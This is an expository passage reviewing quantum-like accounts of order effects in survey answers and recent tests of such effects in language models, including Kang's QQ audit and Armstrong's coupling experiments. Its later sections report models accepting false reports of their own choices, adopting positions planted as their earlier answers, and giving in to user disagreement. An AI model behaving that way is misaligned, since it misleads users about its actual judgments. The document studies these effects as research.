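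In *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* (2018), Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder answer a challenge from Wang and colleagues to find a suitable classical account. They use a class of models they call repeat-choice models, which either guarantee the equality or make it very likely in advance. Overall, these models fit the survey data about as well as the quantum model does. They also object that Wang and colleagues tested the alternatives on pooled answers, which treats all respondents as alike. For some of the classical models, this can lead researchers to reject a model that is true of each individual.

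### Definite beliefs from the start

A different model gets round the problem of the additive effect, and everyone in it has a definite belief about both questions before the interview begins. Masanao Ozawa and Andrei Khrennikov proposed it, and Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision*, explain how it works. Each person answers the first question truthfully and may then revise the other belief. There are three types of people, who could be called steady, matchers and contrarians:

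- Steady people never revise anything.
- Matchers change the other belief if it disagrees with the answer they have just given.
- Contrarians change the other belief if it agrees with that answer.

A matcher who trusts Gore but not Clinton says no to the Clinton question if it comes first, then loses faith in Gore and says no again. If the Gore question comes first, the same person says yes to both. The order effect is as large as it could be, but the two answers match in both orders. Contrarians always give two different answers, and steady people give the same answers in either order. The share of people whose two answers differ therefore can't depend on the order, so q is zero.

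The right mix of these people can produce any of Moore's four types. Contrarians who start with two noes say yes to whichever question comes second, which raises both rates, as in the racial hostility poll. Contrarians who start with two yeses lower both rates. Matchers like the one above produce a consistency effect, and matchers who trust only the less popular politician produce a contrast effect.

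Ozawa and Khrennikov wrote the model in the mathematics of quantum measurement, but every belief in it can be definite throughout, and the first answer reports a stored attitude. The model is a strong counterexample to inferring from the equality that attitudes are constructed, though it doesn't convincingly describe real respondents. It would be odd for people who distrust both politicians to start trusting one because they have just criticised the other. The equality also requires the revisions to balance exactly, so it would generally fail if matchers revised their beliefs only after saying yes.

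Asking the first question again could help separate the two accounts. In the projective model, someone who answers the same question twice in a row always gives the same answer, but an incompatible question in between can change the answer. With the 45° axes, a person who says yes about Clinton and then answers the question about Gore has an even chance of saying yes about Clinton again. In Ozawa and Khrennikov's model, the person always repeats the first answer, even after the question about Gore.

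Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, tested this with 325 people and 12 sets of issues, and report support for the quantum prediction that the answer to a repeated question becomes uncertain. Some people changed their answer, and others repeated it. The projective model can't produce order effects among people who always repeat their answer, so Busemeyer and colleagues describe an extended model in which some respondents judge the question afresh the second time and others remember their first answer and copy it.

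Many of Jenke and King's respondents changed their answers within minutes, but random noise around a fixed attitude would have the same effect, so changed answers aren't specific to quantum models either. To distinguish the projective model from noise, an experiment has to show that an incompatible question disturbs the first answer more than an unrelated question does.

### One line for each answer

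The drawing with two pairs of axes also makes a stronger prediction than the equality. If each answer corresponds to a single line, the chance of moving from "yes" on Clinton to "yes" on Gore depends only on the angle between those lines. It has to be the same in the other direction, and the same again for the two "no" lines:

P(Gore yes | Clinton yes) = P(Clinton yes | Gore yes) = P(Gore no | Clinton no) = P(Clinton no | Gore no)

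In each probability, the answer after the bar is the one given first. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues call these the Grand Reciprocity equations. In the Clinton–Gore poll, the four probabilities, in the order above, are 0.92, 0.74, 0.62 and 0.89. People who said yes about Clinton nearly always said yes about Gore, but many who said no about Clinton still trusted Gore. A single angle can't account for both facts.

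Boyer-Kassem and colleagues tested the equations on the 70 national surveys and two laboratory experiments. The equations failed on 65 of the 72 data sets. The other seven showed no order effect, so explaining them didn't require a quantum model.

This refutes the version of the model that most diagrams show, at least if everyone has the same axes. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues argue that the equations also hold when people's axes differ, because averaging equal quantities keeps them equal. That is true of a plain average over people, but a survey gives a weighted one. Suppose half the population always says yes to both A and B, because their two pairs of axes coincide. The other half always says no to A and yes to B, because their "yes" axis for B is their "no" axis for A. Each person's answers satisfy the equations. In the pooled data, though, the probability of saying yes to B is 1 among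 people who say yes to A, and the probability of saying no to B is 0 among people who say no to A. The equations require these two probabilities to be equal.

Wang and Busemeyer had presented their drawing only as an illustration, and had allowed answers to correspond to larger subspaces. The Grand Reciprocity equations then no longer have to hold, but the QQ equality still does. Larger subspaces also make the model harder to test and interpret. A 45° angle between two lines is easy to read as a description of how someone thinks of Clinton and Gore, but a twenty-dimensional space with a ten-dimensional "yes" is hard to interpret unless the researcher can say what the dimensions stand for.

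### Quantum measurements that break the equality

*Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition*, a 2026 review, still describes the QQ equality as a "falsifiable signature of quantum-like structure". The symmetric repetition and matcher models show that a process without indefinite beliefs can also satisfy the equality. Quantum processes can violate it, because the proof relies on projection, which is only one of the ways a measurement can change a state in quantum theory. Khrennikov (2023), in *Open systems, quantum probability and logic for quantum-like modeling*, calls projection the simplest way and argues that it can't cover all cognitive phenomena. The general theory of quantum instruments allows noisy measurements and measurements that move the state somewhere new after the answer.

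An extreme example shows how far such a measurement can move q. Let questions A and B share the same pair of axes, and let the belief vector start exactly halfway between "yes" and "no". Question B projects the vector in the usual way. Question A produces each answer with the usual probability but always leaves the vector on the "yes" axis, as if discussing the subject had persuaded the person. When A comes first, half the people say no and then yes, and the other half say yes twice. When B comes first, the vector is already on one of the axes when A is asked, so the two answers always match. The probability of different answers is 0.5 in one order and 0 in the other, so q equals 0.5.

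Quantum theory allows this measurement, and it is also plausible, since people sometimes talk themselves into a view. A large q in new data would therefore rule out both the projective model and symmetric repetition, but it wouldn't show whether the answers arose by a quantum or a classical process.

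## Testing the equality on a language model

In July 2026, Kang published what appears to be the first test of the QQ equality on a language model. No other test seems to have followed by early December. Kang could ask the same respondent the questions in both orders and read its exact answer probabilities, whereas Gallup had to compare two halves of a sample.

### Rebuilding the two tables

The equality is about pairs of answers, so Kang needed a table of joint probabilities for each order, like the ones from the Clinton–Gore poll. The audit assembles each table from three measurements:

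1. Ask question A at the start of a conversation and read the probabilities of the two possible answers.
2. Make two copies of the conversation. Write Yes as the model's answer in one copy and No in the other.
3. Ask question B in both copies and read the probabilities again.
4. Multiply the probability of each first answer by the probabilities of the second answers in the copy that contains it.

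The same steps with B first produce the other table.

Suppose the model says yes to A with probability 0.60 when A comes first, and then says yes to B with probability 0.90 after a Yes and 0.20 after a No. The probability of two yeses is 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54, and the probability of a no followed by a yes is 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08. Suppose also that the model says yes to B with probability 0.50 when B comes first, and then yes to A with probability 0.80 after a Yes and 0.25 after a No. The two tables are:

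| Answers | A first | B first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 0.540 | 0.400 |
| Yes to A, No to B | 0.060 | 0.125 |
| No to A, Yes to B | 0.080 | 0.100 |
| No to both | 0.320 | 0.375 |
| **All yeses to A** | 0.600 | 0.525 |
| **All yeses to B** | 0.620 | 0.500 |
| **Two different answers** | 0.140 | 0.225 |

The imbalance q is 0.140 − 0.225 = −0.085, so this imaginary model violates the equality.

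Multiplying the "yes" rates for the two questions assumes that the second answer doesn't depend on the first, which is what the test is meant to check. Asking each question once, in its own conversation, would be much quicker, but multiplying those rates gives the same table whichever question comes first, with 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 for two yeses. Every model would then pass the test on every pair of questions. Multiplying the rates within one order doesn't work either. With A first, the rates of 0.60 and 0.62 would imply that the two answers differ 47.6% of the time, when they actually differ 14% of the time.

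Kang took other precautions for the same reason. Kang always put the first answer in the model's own turn, because pasting the whole exchange into one user message would change the text the model processes. Kang also ran each measurement separately, with nothing carried over from another copy.

For most pairs, the model answered with a letter, and a short key above each question defined the letters. To counterbalance the labels, Kang ran these pairs twice, swapping the letters the second time, and averaged the two sets of tables.

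### How much disagreement order effects can explain

Kang also tested for residual contextuality, which is a stronger condition than a violation of the equality. It means that the answers depend on context in a way that the shifts in the separate "yes" rates can't account for. A pair of questions shows it if the size of q is greater than the order-sensitivity score, which adds up how far each question's "yes" rate moves between first and second place, ignoring direction. In the table above, A moves by 0.075 and B by 0.120, so the score is 0.195.

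The criterion comes from a theory called Contextuality-by-Default. An older theory of contextuality requires each question to have the same distribution of answers in every context, which an order effect violates. In *The Contextuality-by-Default View of the Sheaf-Theoretic Approach to Contextuality*, Dzhafarov (2019) shows how to extend the older theory to cases where the distributions shift.

An example with 1,000 imaginary respondents shows where the criterion comes from. Each has one pair of answers for the A-first order and another for the B-first order. If someone's two answers match in one order and differ in the other, they must have changed at least one answer. The size of q therefore can't exceed the share of people who change their answer to question A plus the share who change their answer to question B. If the "yes" rate for A moves by 0.075 between orders, at least 75 people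 must have changed their answer to A. The order-sensitivity score adds up these minimum shares for the two questions. When q is larger than the score, more answers must have changed than this minimum, with some of the changes cancelling out in the "yes" rates.

In the imaginary example, 0.085 is less than 0.195, so there is no residual contextuality. A real pair from Kang's audit, taken from older opinion surveys, gave these tables:

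| Answers | A first | B first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 0.387 | 0.000 |
| Two different answers | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| No to both | 0.613 | 1.000 |

The "yes" rate for A falls from 0.387 when it is asked first to zero when it is asked second, and the rate for B rises from zero to 0.387. The order-sensitivity score is therefore 0.774, a very large order effect. But the two answers always match, as they would if the model always repeated its first answer, so q is zero. The pair passes the equality and is far from the threshold for contextuality.

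Even a positive result wouldn't show that a model constructs its attitudes or that anything quantum is involved, because a short program can produce one. The program flips a coin to answer whichever question comes first. If B comes second, it copies its answer to A, and if A comes second, it gives the opposite of its answer to B. Every "yes" rate stays at 0.50, so the order-sensitivity score is zero. The two answers never differ when A comes first and always differ when B does, so q is −1 and residual contextuality is at its maximum. The program requires only a record of its previous answer, which a chatbot has in its context.

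### Eighteen pairs of questions

Kang ran the audit on one small chat model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Ten of the 18 pairs came from older surveys, including the Clinton–Gore poll. Three more used survey questions with different names, such as Tony Blair and Gordon Brown, in case the model had memorised the published results. The other five were new, including the pair about job applicants K and L.

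Kang counted a pair as passing if q was within 0.02 of zero. Five pairs passed and 13 failed. The Clinton and Gore pair failed, with a q of 0.18, compared with −0.003 in the Gallup poll.

For eight pairs tied to a particular year, Kang also told the model to answer as an average American adult would have in that year. The results for four of them show how much difference this made:

| Pair | q, asked directly | q, as a survey respondent | Order score, asked directly | Order score, as a survey respondent |
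|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty of Clinton and of Gore | 0.18 | −0.57 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Honesty of Blair and of Brown | 0.18 | −1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Dislike between white and black people | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Affirmative action for minorities and for women | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Only the last pair was stable. The pair on racial dislike passed when Kang asked the model directly but failed badly with the survey instruction. The survey instruction changed q by more than 0.1 on six of the eight pairs. It turned two passes into failures, leaving six failures and two passes.

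Kang certified no pair as contextual under either instruction. When the model was asked directly, 16 pairs were clearly below the threshold and two were too close to call. With the survey instruction, five were clearly below it and three were too close to call.

### When almost every answer is certain

Kang's main finding is that these verdicts are weak evidence of how the model arrives at its answers, because it put nearly all its probability on one answer in almost every case. Kang calls a pair saturated if the more likely answer has a probability above 0.99 in more than half of the measurements. Of the pairs asked directly, 17 of 18 were saturated, as were seven of the eight asked with the survey instruction. In spot checks, the answers in sampled conversations agreed with the measured probabilities, so the saturation wasn't an error in reading them.

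Saturation reduces the test to simple counting. If every probability is 0 or 1, reversing the order can change neither answer, one answer or both:

| Answers that change | Size of q | Order-sensitivity score | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | Holds |
| One | 1 | 1 | Fails |
| Both | 0 | 2 | Holds |

A model passes if it reverses both its answers but fails if it reverses only one. The size of q never exceeds the score, so a completely saturated model can't show residual contextuality on a single set of tables. Many of Kang's results resemble one of these rows. For the job applicants, the "yes" rate hardly changed for K and fell by 0.56 for L. The pair was too close to call because q and the score were therefore both 0.56.

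A firm attitude to Clinton could explain a probability of 0.999, but it shouldn't depend on which letter stands for "yes". For the Clinton–Gore pair, q was −0.56 with one arrangement of the letters and +0.92 with the other, so the average of 0.18 describes neither result. Swapping the letters changed the verdict on four of the 13 pairs that used them, and moved q or the order-sensitivity score by more than 0.3 on eight.

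The pair in the worked example has the same problem. Kang's figures for the separate arrangements imply a "yes" rate on question A of about 0.68 with one and 0.09 with the other, so the pair's 0.387 isn't good evidence of real uncertainty about the question. For these pairs, the format produces at least part of what looks like an opinion.

The affirmative action pair is the best candidate for a firm disposition, because neither the order of the questions nor the survey instruction had much effect. Swapping the letters didn't produce an order effect either. However, a model that always chose the same letter would also have a q and a score of zero in both arrangements, while its opinion reversed whenever the letters did. To rule this out, a researcher has to compare the "favour" rates in the two arrangements, not just q and the score. (The job applicant pair used Yes and No directly, so Kang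 didn't test whether its order effect depends on the labels.)

Kang suggests that further training may make models more likely to commit to an answer, and that a one-letter answer format may add to this, but the pilot wasn't designed to separate these causes. Running the same pairs on a base model and in several answer formats would help separate them.

Saturation is common in other models too. Across 19 instruction-tuned models, Armstrong found that about two-thirds of the answers to the second question in a pair had a probability of at least 0.99 when the model answered that question alone. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) asked newer models each question 33 times, reversing the order of the options in 12 of them. All 33 answers were the same in 82.7% of question-model combinations. A preference for whichever option comes first can't explain those answers, so near-certainty isn't always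 an artefact of the format. Still, 33 identical answers are compatible with a probability of up to about 9% for the other answer.

About a fifth of Armstrong's cases were below 0.90, which suggests a better test of the equality is possible. Armstrong asked 1,800 pairs of questions in both orders, with each possible first answer filled in, and so collected much the same kinds of data as Kang. Other models may also behave differently from the one Kang chose. In Armstrong's data, a yes to the first question made Kang's model more likely to say yes to the second in only 12% of pairs with a survey prompt, but in 81% with an ordinary assistant prompt.

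### One model is not a population

Asking a saturated model the same question 1,000 times doesn't solve the problem, because if "Yes" has a probability of 0.999, about 999 of the answers will be yes. A higher temperature would make the answers more varied, but that variation wouldn't reflect the differences between people that a poll records.

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from the description of one real participant in the European Social Survey, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer for them. When the questions were repeated for the same description, the models' answers varied only 12% as much as real people's answers do after accounting for differences in their descriptions.

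Using many different descriptions, or personas, produces differences between simulated respondents, but the descriptions predict these differences too well. On a common scale based on the variance of the human answers, the descriptions accounted for 0.62 of the variance with Gemini and 0.47 with GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.19 for the real participants. The simulated population is therefore more like a set of typical cases than a sample of individuals.

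Personas also make the equality easier to misread because, as Kang points out, violations in opposite directions can cancel out. If half the personas have a q of +0.3 and the other half have a q of −0.3, the population has a q of zero and passes the test even though every persona fails it.

An uneven mixture of personas can cause the opposite error. Suppose two types of persona both satisfy the equality, but one gives different answers to the two questions 10% of the time and the other 50% of the time. If the first type makes up 60% of the A-first group but 40% of the B-first group, the rates of different answers are 0.26 and 0.34. The population as a whole then fails the equality, with a q of −0.08, so researchers should give both orders to every persona.

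Order effects can also cancel, which can make a population look contextual when none of its members is. Suppose half the personas always say yes to B, and say yes to A only when it comes second. The other half always say no to B, and say yes to A only when it comes first. Every persona gives two different answers with A first and two matching answers with B first, so q is 1. Each persona's order-sensitivity score is also 1, so q does not exceed it and no persona counts as contextual. Across the population, however, half say yes to each question in either order, so the score is zero while q is still 1, and the population meets the criterion for residual contextuality. Averaging over two arrangements of answer letters could have the same effect. Researchers therefore need to report q and the score for each persona and each arrangement, as well as for the average.

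### Contextuality in nouns, animals and pronouns

Other researchers have applied ideas from quantum theory to language models, and some have reported contextuality on a large scale. None of these tests measures how a model evaluates anything.

Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield (2024), in *Quantum-Like Contextuality in Large Language Models*, used BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. A typical example begins with an apple and a strawberry and continues in three ways:

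- The blank is red, and the same one is round.
- The blank is round, and the same one is sweet.
- The blank is sweet, and the other one is red.

The three statements can't all be true of the same two fruits. BERT assigned a probability to each noun in each blank, and Lo and colleagues built the "same one" and "other one" relations into the joint tables. So the contradiction comes from the wording, and BERT determines only how much the probabilities shift between sentences.

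Of nearly 52 million examples, 71.1% were contextual by the Contextuality-by-Default criterion, but only 0.148% were by a criterion based on the older theory. The first figure is also hard to interpret, because a large number of examples lie almost exactly at the limit. Lo and colleagues suggest that BERT often gives nearly all the probability to the same noun in all three sentences, which would put an example there. One example, with the nouns "series" and "sheep", counts as contextual with a total shift of 1.999, when the limit is 2.

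Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language*, tested ChatGPT and Gemini on the phrase "The Animal Acts". The models chose a good example from four combinations, such as "The Horse Growls" and "The Bear Whinnies", and then did the same for other animals and sounds. The test combines four correlations into a score that must lie between −2 and 2 if each choice of animal or sound stays the same whatever it is paired with. People had scored 2.42 in an earlier experiment. In a guided conversation, the models scored 4, the highest possible score and above quantum theory's limit of about 2.83.

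The human data show how a score above 2 can arise. When the available sounds were growls and whinnies, 86% of people chose a combination with the tiger instead of the cat, but only 23% did when the sounds were snorts and meows, presumably because cats meow. The four shifts of this kind add up to about 3.8 on the scale of the score, far more than the 0.42 by which people exceeded the limit of 2. By the Contextuality-by-Default criterion, these shifts are therefore enough to account for the whole excess.

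Two of the researchers, Sassoli de Bianchi and Leporini (2026), reply that this criterion settles a precise question but not whether there is entanglement in their broader sense of a connection in meaning between concepts. They also describe the model tests as exploratory and agree that future tests need independent sessions and random orders. Either way, the test shows that models can match animals to the sounds they make but has no bearing on whether models hold attitudes.

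Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, come closest to addressing whether attitudes are stored or constructed. They asked five models to fill in "he" or "she" in sentences such as "The technician told the customer BLANK could pay in cash." Sometimes an earlier sentence used a pronoun for the other person, here the technician. That pronoun gives no information about the customer's gender, but it strongly affected the models' choices and mostly weakened or removed the link between those choices and common gender stereotypes.

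Kumar and colleagues applied the same criterion as Kang and found contextuality in 19–52% of sentence pairs, depending on the model. They conclude that in these cases a model's bias is "constructed anew in each discourse setting" rather than a stable quantity that context shifts.

However, the formula printed in the paper's appendix can't produce any contextual cases. It calculates the joint behaviour of two pronouns by multiplying their separate rates. In a table built that way, the size of q can never exceed the order-sensitivity score, because changing one rate at a time can't change the product by more than that rate has changed. The reported percentages must therefore depend on some other calculation or on a different meaning of the formula's terms.

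Some models may also have misunderstood the sentences. When Kumar and colleagues asked which of two people the blank referred to, Qwen 2.5 answered correctly 45% of the time and Llama 3.1 58% of the time, where chance is 50%. A model that confuses the technician with the customer could copy the earlier pronoun for that reason alone. The shifts are good evidence that a model's guess about a stranger's gender depends on the surrounding text, but that guess is not an evaluation of the person.

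## How an earlier answer changes a later one

Armstrong's November 2026 experiment directly measures how much one answer changes the next. Its questions, many of which ask for evaluations, cover 120 things in four equal groups: foods, animals, activities such as chess, and social groups such as politicians. Each group has six yes/no questions. Those for politicians include whether most are honest, whether most are competent and whether most are overpaid. Armstrong paired each question about a thing with each of the other five, in both orders, which gives 30 pairs per thing and 3,600 in total.

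For each pair, Armstrong compared the log-odds of a yes to the second question after an inserted Yes and after an inserted No. The coupling is the difference between them:

coupling = log-odds of "yes" after a Yes − log-odds of "yes" after a No

Suppose a model answers Yes to "Is chess mainly a hobby?" with probability 0.60 after answering Yes to "Is chess a sport?", and with probability 0.80 after answering No. The log-odds are 0.41 and 1.39, so the coupling, which is the difference between them, is −0.98. A negative coupling means that a Yes to the first question makes a Yes to the second less likely than a No does. That is reasonable here, since something that counts as a sport is less likely to be mainly a hobby.

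The experiment covered 22 open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 73 billion parameters. In 21 of them, changing the first answer shifted the probability of a yes to the second question by an average of 0.06 to 0.22, depending on the model. In the smallest Qwen3 model, the average shift was 0.71.

In the three base models that Armstrong tested, coupling was positive, meaning the second answer leaned towards the first, in 63%, 74% and 93% of pairs. But in 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, it was positive in fewer than half of the pairs. Symmetric repetition, in which a model sometimes copies its first answer, always produces positive coupling, so it can't be a general account of order effects in chatbots.

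A good simulation should produce some coupling between its answers. In the main version of the experiment, the system prompt told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking an opinion survey. To simulate the same adult throughout, the model has to take its earlier answers into account. An adult who answers yes to "Are most politicians honest?" will probably call politicians trustworthy too.

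### A trace of Yes or No

Armstrong also looked for the cause inside the models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Armstrong subtracted the list for the inserted No from the list for the inserted Yes at the same layer. The difference gives the direction from the No point to the Yes point, which Armstrong calls a commitment direction. It represents how the choice of answer changes the model's internal state at that layer.

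Two traces can point the same way (a similarity of 1), at right angles (0) or in opposite directions (−1). The more similar the traces of two questions were, the more positive their coupling tended to be. This correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across the 22 models and was generally higher in larger models. A correlation of 0.27 to 0.68 remained after Armstrong allowed for similar wording, which might also make questions affect each other.

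The prediction is weakest when the model is less certain of its answer to the second question, which is where it would be most useful. Among the instruction-tuned models, the correlation averaged 0.53 for second questions that the model answered with less than 90% certainty when they were asked alone, compared with 0.75 for those it answered with at least 99% certainty. When the model is that certain, even a large coupling may not change its answer.

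To test whether the traces cause the coupling, Armstrong averaged them over many questions to get one shared direction for each model. As each model ran, Armstrong replaced each point's position along that direction with a fixed, typical value, so that the direction no longer distinguished a Yes from a No. This left at most 17% of the coupling in any model. Doing the same with a random direction left at least 75% of it in the instruction-tuned models.

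The shared direction has little to do with any particular topic. In another test, Armstrong copied the trace of a Yes into the conversation that contained a No, and split the trace into two parts. One part lay along a direction averaged from the other three groups of questions, which for chess were those about foods, animals and social groups. This part reproduced more of the coupling than the remainder did in most models, and the remainder never reproduced more than 16%. The model therefore carries forward from its answer about chess mostly a record of having said Yes or No, and much less an opinion of chess.

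The effect of that record depends largely on the second question. When Armstrong pushed a model's activity a fixed distance in the Yes direction, some questions became more likely to get a yes and others less likely. The share that became less likely was 0%, 0% and 21% in the three base models, and 49%, 14% and 43% in their instruction-tuned versions. It was 96% in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which comes from one of the same base models.

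The system prompt can matter as much as training. Armstrong reran six models with true/false statements instead of questions, and with a prompt that described the model as a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent. This is the share of pairs with positive coupling:

| Model | Survey prompt | Survey prompt, true/false | Assistant prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 12% | 18% | 81% |
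| Qwen2.5-7B | 44% | 46% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 26% | 33% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56% | 35% | 59% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 47% | 47% | 49% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 33% | 46% |

Kang tested the QQ equality on the model in the first row, and a survey instruction changed many of those results too. Armstrong's finding suggests this happened because the instruction can determine whether this model leans towards its first answer or away from it. The two experiments used different questions and prompts, so this is only a likely explanation. The other five models changed much less, so a QQ test on one of them might have depended less on the instruction.

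The experiment has two main limits. First, Armstrong inserted the first answers, and a model may respond differently to an answer it generated. When each question was asked alone, the models were nearly certain of about two-thirds of their answers, so for most first questions, one of the two inserted answers was one the model would almost never have given. Second, every question was yes/no, so the results may not carry over to ratings or free text.

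Third, removing the shared direction also changed some models' answers to single questions, where no earlier answer could interfere. A gentler version of the removal left the first token of the text alone and barely affected how well most models predicted ordinary text. Even then, Qwen3-4B kept the same answer to only 66% of single questions and Qwen3-1.7B to 60%, though 16 of the 19 instruction-tuned models kept at least 90%. The direction is evidently part of how these models say yes or no, so an auditor can't remove it and assume that the remaining answer is the attitude the model would have expressed without the earlier question.

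### Accepting a false report of a choice

If a model has a preference, it should object when someone misreports that preference. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this on 15 models by adapting choice blindness experiments done on people. Each model read two chatbot responses to the same conversation, chose the better one and gave its reasons. The user then congratulated the model on preferring the other response and asked what made that one stronger.

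Nine of the fifteen models accepted a user's false report of which response they had preferred at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 criticised Response A as unhelpful and repetitive, but when the user said the model had preferred A, it praised A as focused and clear.

A model could reject the false report without having a preference, though, because it could still read its choice and reasons in the conversation. Wu therefore ran a version in which the model first gave only a label, without reasons. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of the false reports in this version, up from 1.5%. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the 15 models and fell in one, while six still rejected nearly every false report.

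The label was still in the text, so even DeepSeek-R1 could have used it to identify its choice. It may have given more weight to the user's confident statement than to a single letter. Its earlier near-perfect score evidently depended on the reasons it had written down, so the score is poor evidence of a preference that existed apart from those reasons. The six models that kept rejecting the report could have read the label or compared the two responses again, and the experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

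Wu also tested open disagreement, in which the user described the model's choice correctly, said that the other response was much better and suggested that the model reconsider. Most of the 13 models could tell what they had chosen, but their median rate of giving in was still 91.4%. Two other models were left out because a coding error had mixed a false report into their test.

The models may still have had preferences. Many of the pairs were close, and Wu's 50 human participants agreed with the dataset's labels only 56% of the time. Simonson's objection to experiments that compare options close in value applies here too. It is also reasonable for a chatbot that is supposed to be useful to the user to take the user's opinion of a response into account.

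According to Wu, models accepted false reports more often when their first preference was weak, as we would expect if stronger dispositions were harder to change. But Wu counted a preference as strong if it matched the human annotators' choice. A model can disagree with annotators and still assign a high probability to its choice, so the result needs to be repeated with strength measured by the model's own probabilities.

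### Sticking to one's own answer

Models easily change an answer under pressure from a user, yet they can resist changing one that is presented as their own. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, and then to give a final answer. In half of the conditions the model could see its first answer, and in the other half "xx" replaced it. Some prompts added advice from a fictitious second model.

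Gemma changed its earlier answer 13.1% of the time when that answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. Without any advice, Gemma never changed a visible answer. Showing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 0.21, though the answer added no information about the city.

When the prompt attributed the first answer to another model of similar size, showing that answer made no real difference. Gemma changed it 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Simple copying can't explain the original effect. In an easier task, picking the even number out of two, Kumaran and colleagues sometimes replaced the model's answer with the wrong one. Gemma corrected the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, but changed its answer only 8.8% of the time when the right one was shown.

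Unlike these questions, moral dilemmas have no agreed correct answers. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) asked eight models to respond to 78 dilemmas on a seven-point scale between two options. They then presented each dilemma again with a position the model had not preferred, described as the previous answer of the model, the user or another AI. They counted the model as adopting that position if it now gave the position a higher probability than its original choice.

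GPT-4o adopted 91% of planted positions when they were presented as its own earlier answers, 44% when they were attributed to the user and 17% when they were attributed to another AI. DeepSeek-V3.2 adopted 80%, 61% and 49%, respectively. The effect was much weaker in most of the newer models. GPT-5.4 adopted 12% of the positions presented as its own earlier answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopted 19%, although Qwen-3.7-Max adopted 42%.

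Wang and Koch traced much of this to the word "your". On a subset of the dilemmas, GPT-4o adopted 80.6% of the positions introduced with "Note that your previous answer was", but 13.3% when "your" was removed. For Qwen-3.7-Max, adding "your" to a neutral sentence raised the rate from 10% to 36%. The models had never given these answers, so the effect came from the wording of the prompt rather than from a memory or stored attitude.

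The evidence that these adopted opinions last is weaker. Each time a model adopted a planted opinion, Wang and Koch gave it an argument for its original position, and seven of the eight models still favoured the planted one in 26–47% of cases. They describe this as a model defending a view because it committed to it a round earlier. But the second test was a separate call, and only the repeated sentence about the previous answer could have carried a commitment over from the first. The model was therefore responding to the same cue again, this time alongside a counter-argument.

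Zhuang (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, found that agents' bias towards their own choices varied greatly with the prompt and with how much of the context they kept. The bias also grew when agents perceived that they were in control.

### How much pressure changes an answer

Gemma's stubbornness had limits. When the second model advised the opposite answer, Gemma changed its own 39.2% of the time if it could see it and 85.0% if it couldn't. Some of this is sensible, because advice from a source that is usually right should count. Bayes' rule says how much. If a model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to

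0.80 × 0.30 / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.63

and it should keep its answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma's average response to opposing advice was 2.58 times as large as Bayes' rule allows when its own answer was hidden. A shift of that size would take the confidence in this example down to 0.37, and the model would switch. Its response to supporting advice was only about 1.1 times the correct size. General deference to others would exaggerate both, so Kumaran and colleagues propose a specific oversensitivity to contradiction.

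Wang and Koch found that models resisted arguments about moral dilemmas more when the position argued for was further from their own. They gave models an argument for a position on the other side of the scale. When that position was at most two points from a model's own, the model moved 30–50% of the way towards it. When it was four or more points away, the model moved 7–24% of the way. A model that only followed the latest argument would not respond differently to near and distant positions. However, the prompt reminded the model of its earlier answer, which may have produced some of the resistance.

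They also placed a model in a discussion with three copies of itself that argued for assigned positions. When all three copies opposed the model's first answer, the five more capable models lost confidence in that answer (gave it a probability below one half) in 41.5% of cases, compared with 91.5% for the two less capable ones. Three of the five held their answer most firmly when one copy supported it and two opposed it, even more firmly than when all three agreed. A model's weights are the same in each discussion, so any disposition they contain can't by itself explain why its confidence varied.

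### A disturbed attitude or a new one

We can write the log-odds of the second answer as a sum:

log-odds = *s* + *t*

Here *s* is the log-odds when the question comes alone in a fresh conversation, and *t* is the shift caused by the transcript. Someone who thinks models store attitudes will call *s* the attitude and *t* interference, while someone who thinks models construct them will say *s* is only what the model constructs when the transcript is empty. Both views are consistent with the sum *s* + *t*, so measuring *t* more precisely won't show which is right.

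The experiments show that both a model's disposition and the transcript affect its answers. When Gemma's first answer was hidden and it received no advice, it was less likely to change its answer the more confident it had been. It couldn't see its earlier answer or its confidence, so the link between its two answers must come from the weights and the question. This is good evidence of a disposition, at least on the latitudes of cities. GPT-4o adopted moral positions planted in the transcript, which is equally good evidence that a transcript can produce an opinion the model would not otherwise have expressed.

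Comparing each second answer with the model's answer to the same question in a fresh conversation could extend Armstrong's method. Coupling alone doesn't provide this comparison, because it is zero whenever the Yes and No conversations lead to the same second answer, even if that answer differs from the one in a fresh conversation.

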